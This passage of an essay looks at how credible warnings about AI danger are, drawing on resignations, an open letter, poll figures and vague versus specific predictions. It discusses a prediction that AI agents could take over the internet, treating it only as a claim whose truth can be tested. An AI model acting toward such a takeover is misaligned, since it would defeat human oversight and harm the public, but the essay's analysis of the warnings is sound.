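A warning that the speaker would have given anyway should have no effect, however alarming it sounds. The employee's warning has the most effect, because few people would make such a sacrifice over a danger that wasn't there. But the last row assumes that the person was watching this one employee from the start. AI companies have thousands of staff, and news media report on the one who resigns. Even if only one in a thousand would leave over an imaginary danger, somebody probably would. Garton Ash mentions an open letter in which more than a thousand people from leading AI companies called for a slowdown. The letter avoids the problem of relying on a single dissenter, though signing it is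 a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a job.

In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies and 73% were concerned about human survival, so at least 47% must have been both distrustful and concerned. If people dismissed warnings from companies they distrusted, the share who were both should be smaller than the 54% expected if the two views were unrelated. The published figures don't show whether it is.

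Distrust of AI executives can reduce people's fear of AI if they think the executives exaggerate the danger, or increase it if they think the executives are careless. CBS News found that people tended not to expect AI companies to manage the technology responsibly by themselves, which is distrust of the second kind. A company could then lose credibility every time it warned the public and still leave people more worried. An experiment could separate the two effects by giving several groups the same warning, each from a different speaker (a chief executive, a former employee or a scientist with no ties to the industry), then asking about the danger and about the speaker.

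Vagueness makes the problem worse. If a speaker says only that AI could end humanity, the warning can never be proved wrong, and only the end of humanity would prove it right. Because giving it carries little risk for the speaker, listeners don't learn much from it. Listeners can also fill in the details themselves, so of two people who agree with the warning, one may picture a robot army and the other a failed power grid.

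Amodei's warning about AI agents taking over the internet is more specific, because he gave a period of six to 12 months from September 2026. A takeover by September 2027 would clearly confirm the warning. But he wrote about what agents could be capable of, so if there is no takeover, he could say that agents had the capability but no swarm used it, or that the safeguards worked. OpenAI's goal of an automated AI researcher by March 2028 is easier to check. Reaching it would show that the company was right about its technology, but people would still have to judge whether the technology was dangerous.
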